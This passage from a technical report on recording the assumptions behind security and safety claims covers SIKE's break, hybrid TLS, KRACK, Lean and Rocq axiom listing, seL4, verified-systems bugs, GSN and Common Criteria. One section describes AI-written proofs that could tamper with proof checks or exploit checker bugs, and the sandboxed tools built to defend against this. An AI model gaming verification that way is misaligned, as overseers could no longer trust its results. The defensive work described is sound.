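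The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 in work unrelated to SIKE. SIKE's supporters had pointed to a decade of study without a serious attack, but that record reflected only the work of people who had studied SIKE.

### Public registers of hardness assumptions

The break left many people unsure how much of isogeny-based cryptography was still secure. The assumption that the maze problem stays hard when Alice and Bob publish the extra points had failed, but the maze problem itself was unbroken. Outsiders could not easily tell which schemes relied on the failed assumption. Researchers responded with a public website, *Is SIKE broken yet?*, which keeps schemes, assumptions and attacks in three separate files.

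Each scheme's entry lists the assumptions it needs. Each assumption's entry lists the attacks that break it and any other assumptions whose failure would break it too. A contributor who adds an attack therefore only has to link it to the assumptions it breaks directly. A script builds the website from the files, and readers can follow the links from those assumptions to the schemes.

Two variants of SIDH show why it helps to separate assumptions from schemes. The site lists Castryck and Decru's attack as needing a starting curve with a known special structure. Using a different starting curve therefore looked like a possible repair, and the site records variants that do so under a more general assumption. Damien Robert then extended the attack to any starting curve, which broke that assumption and the variants that relied on it. One variant also had the weakness of needing a trusted setup,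 because nobody knows another way to generate a suitable starting curve.

The schemes that survived don't publish the extra points. They include CSIDH, another key exchange, and SQIsign, a method for digital signatures. In 2022 Pope reported only that people believed the attack would not extend to these two. *Survey of isogeny-based signature schemes resistant to Castryck–Decru attack* (Bobrysheva, Zelenetsky and Davydov, 2026) still sorts the resistant signature schemes into two families, one based on CSIDH and the other on SQIsign. A scheme that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to others. The site also lists a quantum algorithm that weakens the assumption behind CSIDH, and an attack that breaks the proposed parameters of a related scheme, OSIDH.

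Unlike de Kleer's labels, the site's format can't record that either of two assumptions would be enough. A scheme that lists several assumptions needs all of them. This suits individual schemes, but it can't describe a protocol that combines two schemes as a precaution.

Martin Albrecht's *SIS with Hints Zoo* covers a different family of problems, based on the Short Integer Solution problem (SIS). In SIS, the solver gets a large table of random numbers and has to find a list of small whole numbers, not all zero, that satisfies a set of equations built from the table. Cryptographers have studied SIS for decades, but newer protocols often need a variant in which the attacker also gets hints, such as solutions to related equations, and each variant is a new assumption.

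Albrecht tags six of the Zoo's 11 main entries. One is marked BROKEN, which means there is a known attack. Three are marked STANDARD, which means somebody has proved each at least as hard as a problem without hints. Two are marked EQUIVALENT, which means somebody has proved each at least as hard as another problem with hints. The STANDARD tag requires a proof that covers parameters people would use. The k-R-ISIS assumption doesn't get it, because the known proofs cover only cases that seem useless in practice. A register for AI systems could borrow this rule, since a test report can also be correct but cover the wrong conditions.

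The broken entry is a knowledge assumption that Albrecht and colleagues had proposed. Hoeteck Wee and David Wu found a way to produce the supposedly impossible answers, and the Zoo describes the assumption as invalidated "at least 'morally'". The hedge is understandable because a strict refutation would have to rule out every possible extractor. Another entry, ISISf, is as hard as SIS if one of its components is a random oracle, but the version its inventors proposed for use replaces the oracle with a simple formula.

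Researchers are still producing evidence for the untagged entries. *Hardness of hinted ISIS from the space-time hardness of lattice problems* (Albrecht, Lai and Postlethwaite, 2026) shows that a series of efficient algorithms for certain problems with hints would lead to an algorithm for general lattice problems that combines speed with small memory in a way no known algorithm does. Such an algorithm would contradict a published conjecture. The result is a reason to believe that the problems with hints are hard, but it also adds the conjecture to the list of assumptions that could fail.

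### Hybrid key exchange

Hybrid key exchange provides the kind of alternative that the format of *Is SIKE broken yet?* can't record. Two computers run two key exchanges at once, usually an old one based on elliptic curves and a new one designed to resist quantum computers. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) specifies the method for TLS. The computers join the two resulting secrets end to end and feed them into the hash-based procedure that TLS already uses to derive its keys. The final key stays secret if at least one of the exchanges is secure, provided that the hash function's output is unpredictable whichever of its inputs is the secret one.

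Some early trials used SIKE, so they tested this arrangement under real conditions. Cloudflare's *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment* describes a 53-day trial with Google in 2019 that divided users of test versions of Chrome into three groups. One group used X25519, a standard elliptic-curve exchange, on its own. Another combined X25519 with SIKE, and the third combined it with HRSS, a lattice-based method. The trial produced more than 10 million records in its first 40 days.

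Nobody rejected SIKE on security grounds. Its public keys were small, at about 330 bytes against 1,100 for HRSS, but it needed much more computation. *Real-world measurements of structured-lattices and supersingular isogenies in TLS* (ImperialViolet, 2019) reports the browser-side results. The small keys gave a net advantage only on the slowest 5% of connections, although the trial somewhat favoured SIKE by leaving out devices with weaker processors. ImperialViolet concluded that lattices were the better choice for TLS.

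Three years later, the X25519 layer was all that protected the SIKE group's traffic. As Bernstein points out in his message, the companies had encrypted real users' data with SIKE, and only their decision to keep the older layer prevented today's attackers from reading it. To show what the users lost, let E be the assumption that ordinary computers cannot break X25519, S the assumption that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can break SIKE, and H the assumption about the hash function.

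| Claim about traffic recorded in 2019 | Support in 2019 | Support since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with ordinary computers cannot read it | {E, H} and {S, H} | {E, H} |
| Attackers with a large quantum computer cannot read it | {S, H} | None |

The older layer, X25519, preserved the first claim but not the second, because a large quantum computer would break it. Anyone who recorded those connections in 2019 can wait for such a machine to decrypt them, and software updates can't protect recordings that already exist. H appears in every support set, so a suitable flaw in the hash function could break the hybrid even if both key exchanges were sound.

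Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also offered SIKE and two other new methods, BIKE and Kyber, on several of its security services, pairing each with an elliptic-curve exchange. By 25 January 2023, AWS had dropped SIKE and BIKE from these services and kept only Kyber. This wasn't necessarily a response to the attack, because the attack didn't affect BIKE, and NIST had by then selected Kyber.

Hybrids have since become standard. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Westerbaan and Stebila, 2026) defines three combinations of elliptic curves with ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. Cloudflare (2025) reported in October that most of the human traffic it handles used post-quantum encryption.

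Yoav Nir, in the message Bernstein was replying to, describes a hybrid as suiting people who worry about both quantum computers and attacks on the new algorithms, but who are willing to bet that the two won't both arrive while the key still matters. There is some reason to accept the bet, since the known quantum attack on elliptic curves doesn't work on lattices. But nobody has proved that the elliptic-curve and lattice assumptions can't fail together, and ETH and other assumptions did fail together in October 2026.

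### KRACK and the missing assumption

A protocol can also fail while its security theorem remains true. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced KRACK, an attack on WPA2, which protected most Wi-Fi networks. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) discusses how the flaw went unnoticed even though researchers had formally proved the protocol's handshake secure.

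In the handshake, a device and an access point exchange four messages. When the third arrives, the device installs the new key, replies with the fourth, and starts to encrypt data. It numbers its packets from a fixed starting value, and the encryption is safe only if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key. If the fourth message is lost, the access point sends the third again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the numbering. An attacker could force this by blocking the fourth message.

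The key and the packet number together determine a stream of random-looking bits, which the device combines with the data to hide it. After the reset, the device reuses the streams from old packets to hide new ones. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out its stream and read the other packet that used it.

The earlier proof had established that the key stays secret and that the device and the access point verify each other's identity. Both properties held throughout the attack, because the attacker never learned the key. The model behind the proof left out the installation of the key, so it couldn't represent a device that installs one twice. The encryption method relied on packet numbers never repeating. An entry reading "a device installs each key only once" would have connected the proof to this requirement, but neither the people who analysed the handshake nor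 those who analysed the encryption had a reason to write it.

The invented team could make a similar mistake with A1. As worded, A1 requires only that every text go through review, so it would still hold if somebody edited a text between approval and release. The entry should say that the released text is identical to the approved one, which the release system can check by comparing fingerprints.

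Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to the KRACK attacks on WPA2, found new variants in 2018 that bypassed them, and proposed better ones. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The model covers key installation and several other mechanisms, and it drops the usual simplification that encryption is perfect, so the modelled attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers. It reproduces the attacks when the countermeasures are absent, and the researchers used it to prove that a suitable set of countermeasures stops them. They had to analyse the mechanisms together because the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages and its parts interact so subtly that the researchers saw little hope of proving them secure one at a time.

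## How formal verification lists what a proof takes for granted

Checking the old handshake proof by computer would not have exposed KRACK, because the missing assumption concerned something the model left out. Formal verification, which uses software to prove properties of programs or mathematical objects, always has this limit, but it can produce part of an assumption register automatically.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does the checking because there are so many steps. People write the proof as code in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

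A proof still depends on two kinds of assumption after a proof assistant has checked it. Logical axioms are statements that the proof assistant accepts without proof, and software can list them. A theorem about a real system also depends on statements about the world, such as that the processor works as its manual describes. People have to write these down because software can't find them.

### Listing the axioms behind a theorem

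In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, prints every axiom that the theorem's proof uses, directly or indirectly. Lean stores a finished proof as a structure that names the definitions and earlier theorems it relies on. The command looks inside each of these, then inside whatever they rely on, and so on until it finds nothing new, collecting the axioms on the way. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, applies it to a function that finds the next odd number and carries a proof that its answer is odd:

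`'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`

This result is normal, because the three names are Lean's standard axioms, which most of its mathematics uses. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped by that relation. Some theorems need none of these axioms. In a course note, *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026), the command lists no axioms for the theorem that a + b = b + a for whole numbers.

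In Lean, someone who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that the tick marks in the editor don't show whether a theorem uses an earlier one with a gap. But `sorryAx` will appear in the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

A proof can also run a calculation and trust the answer. For example, Lean's `native_decide` command can prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500 by running compiled code. This is fast, but the theorem then depends on the whole compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Older versions of Lean recorded this dependence with one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. This changed in version 4.29, according to *verify proof*, the documentation for a proof checker from the AI mathematics company Axiom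 Math. Each use of `native_decide` now adds its own axiom stating exactly what the calculation found, so an auditor can question one calculation without questioning them all.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. According to Rocq's *vernacular commands*, it also reports any disabled safety checks, such as the check that recursive definitions terminate. If there is nothing to report, it prints "Closed under the global context". An unfinished proof appears in the list under its own name because Rocq turns it into an axiom. According to OCaml's *Module Assumptions*, the code behind the command looks even inside proofs that Rocq otherwise keeps sealed, and builds a graph of which items depend on which.

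These lists are close to support sets, but each describes only one proof, and another proof of the same theorem might need fewer axioms. Suppose the invented team declares A1 to A5 as axioms in Lean and proves both of its claims. The list for C2 will show only the assumptions that the chosen proof uses. If the team deduces C2 from C1, the list will include A3, which C2 doesn't need. To get de Kleer's label for C2, the team would have to write a separate proof for each support set.

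The team could instead put its assumptions into the theorem, as "if A1 to A4 hold, then C1 holds". The command would then print only standard axioms, because it doesn't list conditions in the statement. A theorem that begins "if ETH holds" can therefore still show only standard axioms now that ETH is false. Conditions are safer than new axioms, though, since a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean's manual declares a falsehood as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Readers have to check both the axiom list and the statement to see what a theorem assumes.

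A project can also save the expected list and make its build fail if the list changes, so that an update to someone else's library can't add an axiom unnoticed. This check is one of the few indicators in a register that take almost no effort to run.

### Checking proofs that AI systems write

Until recently these checks mainly had to catch honest mistakes. In an online discussion (Rute and Kudryashov, 2025), Kudryashov explained that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, relied on warnings about `sorry` and on reviewers who would reject a new axiom. This worked well as long as nobody deliberately tried to get around these checks.

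Lean's guide now treats unreviewed AI-written proofs like proofs from someone trying to cheat. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it builds, so a hostile file could tamper with the check or with the meaning of the theorem. For high-risk cases, the guide recommends comparator. According to *Comparator*, the tool's page on Lean's package directory, Reservoir, someone trustworthy first writes the statement without a proof. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks that the submission proves the same statement, that it uses only axioms on a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts it. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs uses comparator. Another tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submission with a target statement and allows only the three standard axioms,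 according to its Reservoir page.

Axiom Math's checker lets users permit every axiom whose name matches a pattern, which is convenient for `native_decide`. The company advises against this for untrusted code, because an attacker can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

Comparator's documentation includes a small assumption register. The conclusion that a proof is valid depends on several premises, including that the user did not compile the submission beforehand, that the sandbox is secure, and that Lean's kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, an independently written kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. The conclusion then has two support sets, one for each kernel.

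How much this helps depends on whether the kernels share mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of bugs found in 2026 in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked, but was worried enough to write `con-leche`, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

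These tools were used on a large scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file in a second pass, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

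The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds checks by `con-leche` and several other programs. It also covers whether the theorem is in fact the Riemann Hypothesis, which no axiom list can show. Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

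That comparison is easy to skip. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written code needs several tests, which nobody had yet applied systematically to these papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "Lean code" and a clean axiom list could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the whole result.

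A statement can also allow an unintended solution. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to supply a statement S and prove that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when S is. The intended S is simply "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver supplies a definition.

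### What the seL4 proofs assume

For software, a faithful statement is still not enough, because the program has to run on a real machine. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that about 10,000 lines of its C code behave exactly as specified. Further proofs show that a program can't change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions in plain language.

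| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The hand-written machine-level code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly, with no side effects on its own behaviour |
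| Boot code | About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access | No device that can write to memory without going through the processor overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels (confidentiality only) | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak |

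The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. Their model leaves out timing, so one program might learn another's secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only leaks through the channels in the model. Functional correctness and integrity don't depend on this assumption, so a timing attack gives no reason to doubt them.

The virtual memory entry carries a different kind of risk. The developers proved each condition they thought of, but the proof assistant doesn't check whether they missed any. If they did, every proof would still go through, as happened with WPA2.

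Direct memory access shows how an assumption can pass from one team to another. A faulty driver can break the kernel's security only if its device has direct access to memory. Anyone who builds a product on the kernel must therefore verify the drivers for such devices or leave the devices out.

The list has also become shorter. The proof still assumed a correct compiler when *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) described it, because a proof about C code may not hold for a program that the compiler has mistranslated. An automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code, so compiler bugs matter only if they affect the translation of this kernel.

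This works only on supported processor architectures and with the right compiler settings, so anyone who builds seL4 another way has to list the compiler as an assumption again. It also requires trusting new tools, and the developers acknowledge that two of them, Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than the proof assistants.

The developers separately assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that their proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, checked the proof correctly. They think the assumptions in the table are much more likely to cause trouble, and their records support this. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same configurations, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about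 the hardware and the compiler. The project is reporting on its own work, but it also runs hundreds of tests on the assumed parts for every change.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

The rule about drivers is part of an assume-guarantee contract, which requires a component to behave in a stated way provided its surroundings meet stated conditions. Let E stand for the conditions and P for the required behavior. A component satisfies its contract if P holds whenever E does. If E does not hold, the contract places no requirement on the component.

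Contracts let engineers reason about a whole system without opening up each part. Suppose that one component has conditions E₁ and promise P₁, a second has E₂ and P₂, and the surroundings of the whole system satisfy E. Both promises hold if

- E implies E₁, and
- E and P₁ together imply E₂.

The engineers derive E₁ from E. The first component ensures P₁ when E₁ holds, and P₁ and E together imply the conditions the second component needs to ensure P₂.

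For example, the invented team could split its system into a review service and a release gate. The review service guarantees that every approval carries a fingerprint of the exact text the reviewer judged, if texts arrive whole. The gate guarantees that it releases only texts whose fingerprint appears on at least two approvals, if approvals carry the right fingerprint. Let E be the assumption that texts arrive whole, that nobody can forge an approval and that no two texts have the same fingerprint. Under E, every released text is identical to one that received at least two approvals. This is the stricter version of A1 motivated by KRACK.

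Only E now needs to be recorded as an assumption, since each component's engineers must prove or test its promise. If someone later replaces the review service with one that fingerprints a summary, P₁ fails, and the register shows that the gate's condition is no longer met.

The rule fails if each component relies on the other. Suppose the review service guarantees that it will approve no text with a malicious link if the gate removes such links, and the gate guarantees that it will release no malicious link if the review service rejects every text that has one. If neither component checks for links and a malicious one gets through, both conditions are false, so neither component has broken its contract. Logically, "P₁ if P₂" and "P₂ if P₁" are both true when P₁ and P₂ are both false.

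Circular reasoning can be sound if each step depends only on earlier ones. Suppose two servers each store a setting that starts as "safe", and at every step each server copies the other's previous value. If both settings are safe at one step, both are safe at the next, so they will always be safe. This reasoning doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two reviewers each promise to deliver a verdict if the other eventually does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. A register should therefore flag any loop in which components' guarantees are used as evidence for one another, and someone should check that the argument has a starting point outside the loop.

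Andronick and colleagues planned to verify whole systems built on seL4 in this compositional way. Their framework states every theorem that a system-wide property needs and combines the separate proofs into one. Since the kernel confines untrusted programs, nobody has to verify what those programs do. But whoever sets up the system has to meet the kernel's conditions. Integrity, for example, requires that they not give isolated components write access to one another.

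The approach can also save work. Andronick and colleagues put the original functional correctness proof at 25 person-years, whereas the integrity proof, which builds on it, took less than one.

### Bugs in three verified systems

A verified program also relies on assumptions about how its network, disk and libraries behave, and often nobody has written these down. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for the consequences in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof.

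The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and documentation to find assumptions, then tried to break those assumptions. One of their tools interfered with the network and file system in ways an operating system permits, such as duplicating packets or returning spurious errors. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified software, appeared in the others.

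They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that coordinate the servers, which are notoriously hard to implement. The affected interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long. The table gives some of the assumptions that failed.

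| Assumption | What can happen instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One read from the network returns a whole request | The read returns only part of it | A Verdi server crashes |
| The network delivers each update exactly once | A packet arrives twice | A Chapar user sees a reply but not the message it answers |
| If a server can't open its saved data, there is none | The operating system has a temporary fault | Verdi recovers as if earlier operations had never happened |
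| There is always enough working memory | One server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | The leading Verdi server crashes |
| The build tool notices if the prover crashes | It stops reading after the first message | IronFleet's tools accept any program as verified |

The release gate in the earlier example could fail in the same way as Chapar. If the network delivers one reviewer's approval twice and the gate counts both, it releases a text that only one reviewer approved. The contract should have required approvals from two different reviewers.

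The memory failure occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. The proof covered the answers the program computes but not how much memory it needs.

The last bug in the table could do the most damage to a register because it creates false evidence. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. The build tool then reported success, even for a program containing a false assertion.

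The specification bugs are harder to notice because the software itself may work perfectly. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, as users would want, but the specification didn't require them to. The researchers changed seven lines to turn this feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail because it tested a condition that the previous line had already established.

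Breaking a program to see whether its proof still succeeds is a good way to find out what a specification leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues automated this, but their tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find a suitable change to one IronFleet function.

For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use. Of the 555 reports, 12 were of protocol bugs, and all four systems had some. The researchers warn against comparing the counts directly, since those systems have far more features and users, and three prototypes are a small sample. But the result agrees with an earlier study they cite, which found more than 325 bugs in C compilers, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. The seL4 project quotes that study's finding that the middle-stage bugs found in every other compiler were absent from CompCert.

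Later, less systematic evidence supports the same conclusion. seL4's defects have all been in unverified code, and the proof-checker bugs of 2026 show that verification tools still need testing. *finding bugs in raft implementations*, by the software-testing company Antithesis, describes bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but a proof about a specification doesn't cover code that programmers write by hand.

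Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit that tests the assumptions at the boundary of the verified code rather than the code itself. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs but misses the memory failure, the check in Chapar that could never fail, and a fault that made IronFleet's verifier report success after a user had interrupted it.

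## How assurance cases and security certificates attach assumptions to claims

Engineers write most safety arguments in ordinary language, so no command can list the assumptions behind them as `#print axioms` does for a proof. Someone has to decide what counts as an assumption and which claims depend on it. Assurance cases and security certificates have rules for this, but a document can follow the rules and still be misleading.

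### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram an assurance case. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the 1990s, and volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional group, now maintain it. The current version is the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

A goal in GSN is a claim. A strategy explains how several smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to evidence such as a test report. A context defines terms or describes the setting, a justification gives the reason for a choice, and an assumption is a statement that the argument leaves unsupported. Adelard, a company that makes software for assurance cases, says an assumption can also mark a point that another party will address.

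Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. In *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation for the free drawing tool gsn2x, "supported by" arrows lead to goals, strategies and solutions, and "in context of" arrows lead to the background elements. A diagram for C1 might contain the following.

| Element | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | At most 0.725% of faulty texts get out (C1) | Top |
| Context | The team's written definition of a faulty text | Background to G1 |
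| Strategy S1 | Calculate the chance that at least two of the three reviewers miss a fault | Supports G1 |
| Justification | A text needs two approvals, so a faulty one gets out only after two misses | Background to S1 |
| Assumption A3 | The reviewers miss faults independently of one another | Background to S1 |
| Goal G2 | Every text goes through review before release (A1) | Supports S1 |
| Goal G3 | Each reviewer in service misses at most 5% of faulty texts | Supports S1 |
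| Solution | The report of the test on 2 March | Supports G3 |
| Assumption A4 | The versions in service are the versions tested | Background to G3 |

A2 is no longer an assumption, because the diagram includes the test report that supports it.

An assumption covers the element it belongs to and everything below that element, so engineers don't have to repeat it. A4 covers G3 and the test report. A3 covers the strategy, and so also G2 and G3, although neither of them needs it. A failed assumption also affects the goals above it. If A3 fails, G1 loses its only strategy, and any larger goal that relied on G1 alone would lose its support.

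The position of an assumption therefore matters. If the team drew C1 and C2 under one top goal and attached A3 to that goal, C2 would seem to need independence as well. GSN's supporting arrows also look the same whether a goal needs all of the arguments below it or only one, so the team would have to explain in words that either of C2's two arguments is enough. De Kleer's labels are more exact about this, but a colleague new to the system will find the diagram easier to follow.

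Context elements can hide assumptions. Graydon argues in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that the definitions of context allow several readings, so people may trust a safety claim more than the argument justifies. Suppose the team adds a context element that reads "reviewer configuration of 2 March". One reader may take this to limit C1 to that configuration. Another may take it to state that the configuration is still in service, which is A4. If the supplier then updates a reviewer, the first reader concludes that C1 no longer applies, and the second concludes that A4 is false. The team can avoid this confusion by writing A4 as an assumption.

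SCSC also describes how to translate GSN into SACM, a standard data format for assurance cases. The translation turns each assumption into a claim labeled "assumed". Software can then collect every declared assumption in a case, much as Lean's command collects axioms, but it can't find assumptions that nobody declared.

In modular GSN, separate teams can write their parts of an argument as separate modules. The engineers who build the release path argue for A1 in their own module and mark it as public. The analyst who calculates C1 then makes G2 an away goal, which repeats the engineers' goal and names the module that contains their argument. The analyst's argument now also depends on any assumptions the engineers made. If they established A1 only for texts that arrive through the normal queue, C1 covers only those texts, and the analyst has to check whether any texts arrive another way.

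If the teams don't want their modules to refer directly to each other, they can put the connection in a contract module. This records which public goal supports which goal elsewhere, and the contexts and assumptions that both sides accept. Engineers who replace the release system can then compare their new argument with the contract and leave the analyst's module unchanged. A contract module resembles an assume-guarantee contract, but its statements are in ordinary language, so people have to judge whether the two sides match. According to its *Standard support*, the tool gsn2x handles modules but not the contracts between them.

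### Common Criteria certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smart cards to operating systems. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), divides the security problem into threats, the security policies of the organisations involved, and assumptions about the product's surroundings. One of its sample assumptions is that users will not write down their passwords.

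Evaluators take the assumptions as true and don't test them. An assumption may therefore concern only the product's surroundings, not its behaviour, since a developer could otherwise assume that the product works. Evaluators can still object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product.

However, the developer can partly decide what counts as part of the product. If there isn't enough evidence to evaluate a third party's component, the standard treats it as part of the product's environment, with a statement that it works as intended. If the invented team applied this rule to the two reviewers that its supplier hosts, it might get a certificate for the rest of the system, but that certificate would depend on the untested assumption that those two reviewers work.

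Each assumption must lead to at least one objective for the surroundings, something that people or equipment outside the product must achieve. A table shows which objectives belong to which assumptions, and it must come with an explanation of why achieving the objectives would make each assumption true. Every objective must trace back to a threat, policy or assumption.

A protection profile applies these rules to a whole category of products. The *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), from the US National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), covers the hardware and built-in software of servers, laptops and similar machines. It labels nine assumptions and traces each to an objective. The last column below is an assessment of the match and is not part of the profile.

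| Assumption | Objective | Would the objective make it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A.TRUSTED_ADMIN: administrators are trustworthy and act in the interest of the organisation's security | OE.TRUSTED_ADMIN: the administrator is not careless, negligent or hostile, and follows security policy | Yes. The two statements are nearly the same |
| A.ROT_INTEGRITY: the components on which all other security checks rely contain nothing malicious | OE.SUPPLY_CHAIN: the manufacturer prevents tampering between manufacture and delivery | Partly. Somebody could have put a malicious feature into the design |
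| A.MFR_ROT: the manufacturer's main signing key is secure | OE.TRUSTED_ADMIN | No. The customer's administrator doesn't control that key |

The third row would be a serious problem in a register. Somebody who stole the signing key could make malicious updates look genuine, and the table makes a person who can do nothing about this responsible for preventing it. The same objective covers seven of the nine assumptions, including the honesty of the manufacturer's developers. It also covers the security of the supply chain, although the profile has a separate objective for that.

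The earlier version, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2022), suggests how this happened. Its explanation for A.TRUSTED_ADMIN appears word for word in six other rows, as though somebody had copied it down the column. The 2026 revision put the right assumption's name into each explanation but left the objectives unchanged. Every assumption has an objective and every objective has an assumption, so a check for empty cells would find nothing wrong.

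The revision also made one assumption harder to test. The 2022 version assumed that the platform was physically protected and listed the uses to which this did not apply. The 2026 version assumes only that the platform has "varying levels of protections". No observation could contradict this assumption, so an indicator could not show that it had failed.

Some entries labelled as assumptions are really limitations. The profile for network devices from ND iTC (2025), an international group of specialists in such equipment, excludes traffic that only passes through a device, and refers readers to the assumption A.NO_THRU_TRAFFIC_PROTECTION. This assumption only describes what the certificate doesn't cover, and a buyer can't make it true or false by changing the device's surroundings.

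Even so, a list of labelled assumptions shows a buyer what remains to be done. If the product needs honest administrators, for example, the standard suggests writing penalties for malicious behaviour into the administrators' contracts. But the certificate stays valid whether or not the buyer does so, and the evaluators never find out.

### Conditions that suppliers pass on

Railway and car manufacturers also buy parts whose safety depends on how the manufacturer uses them. Their standards go further than the Common Criteria by requiring the customer to respond to the supplier's conditions.

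EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic railway signalling systems, requires a supplier's safety case to list safety-related application conditions, the rules that anyone using the product must follow. For example, the maker of a track sensor might require an inspection every six months. A company that builds the sensor into a signalling system must either show in its own safety case that it fulfils the condition or add the condition to its own list for the railway operator. A condition can pass through several companies this way, and each must account for it.

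ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier designs before knowing which vehicle will use it. A chip maker, for instance, has to assume what safety requirements a braking system will place on the chip and what the rest of the system will do. It might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The vehicle maker later compares these assumptions with the actual design. If one is wrong and the difference threatens safety, the vehicle or the chip has to be changed.

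The main difference from railway practice is that an automotive supplier has to guess its customer's needs as well as state conditions of use. A chip that reliably detects its own faults within 10 milliseconds may meet its specification but be unsuitable for a brake that needs them detected within 5. Railway conditions mostly fail because somebody doesn't follow them, but an automotive assumption may have been wrong for the customer's vehicle from the start.

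The invented team could adopt the railway rule for its outside supplier. Suppose the supplier's service reads only the first 20,000 words of a text. The supplier would list this as a condition, and the team would either block longer texts or tell its users not to submit them. If the team did neither, a long text could get two approvals from reviewers that had never seen its last pages, and A1 would be false in any useful sense.

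### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

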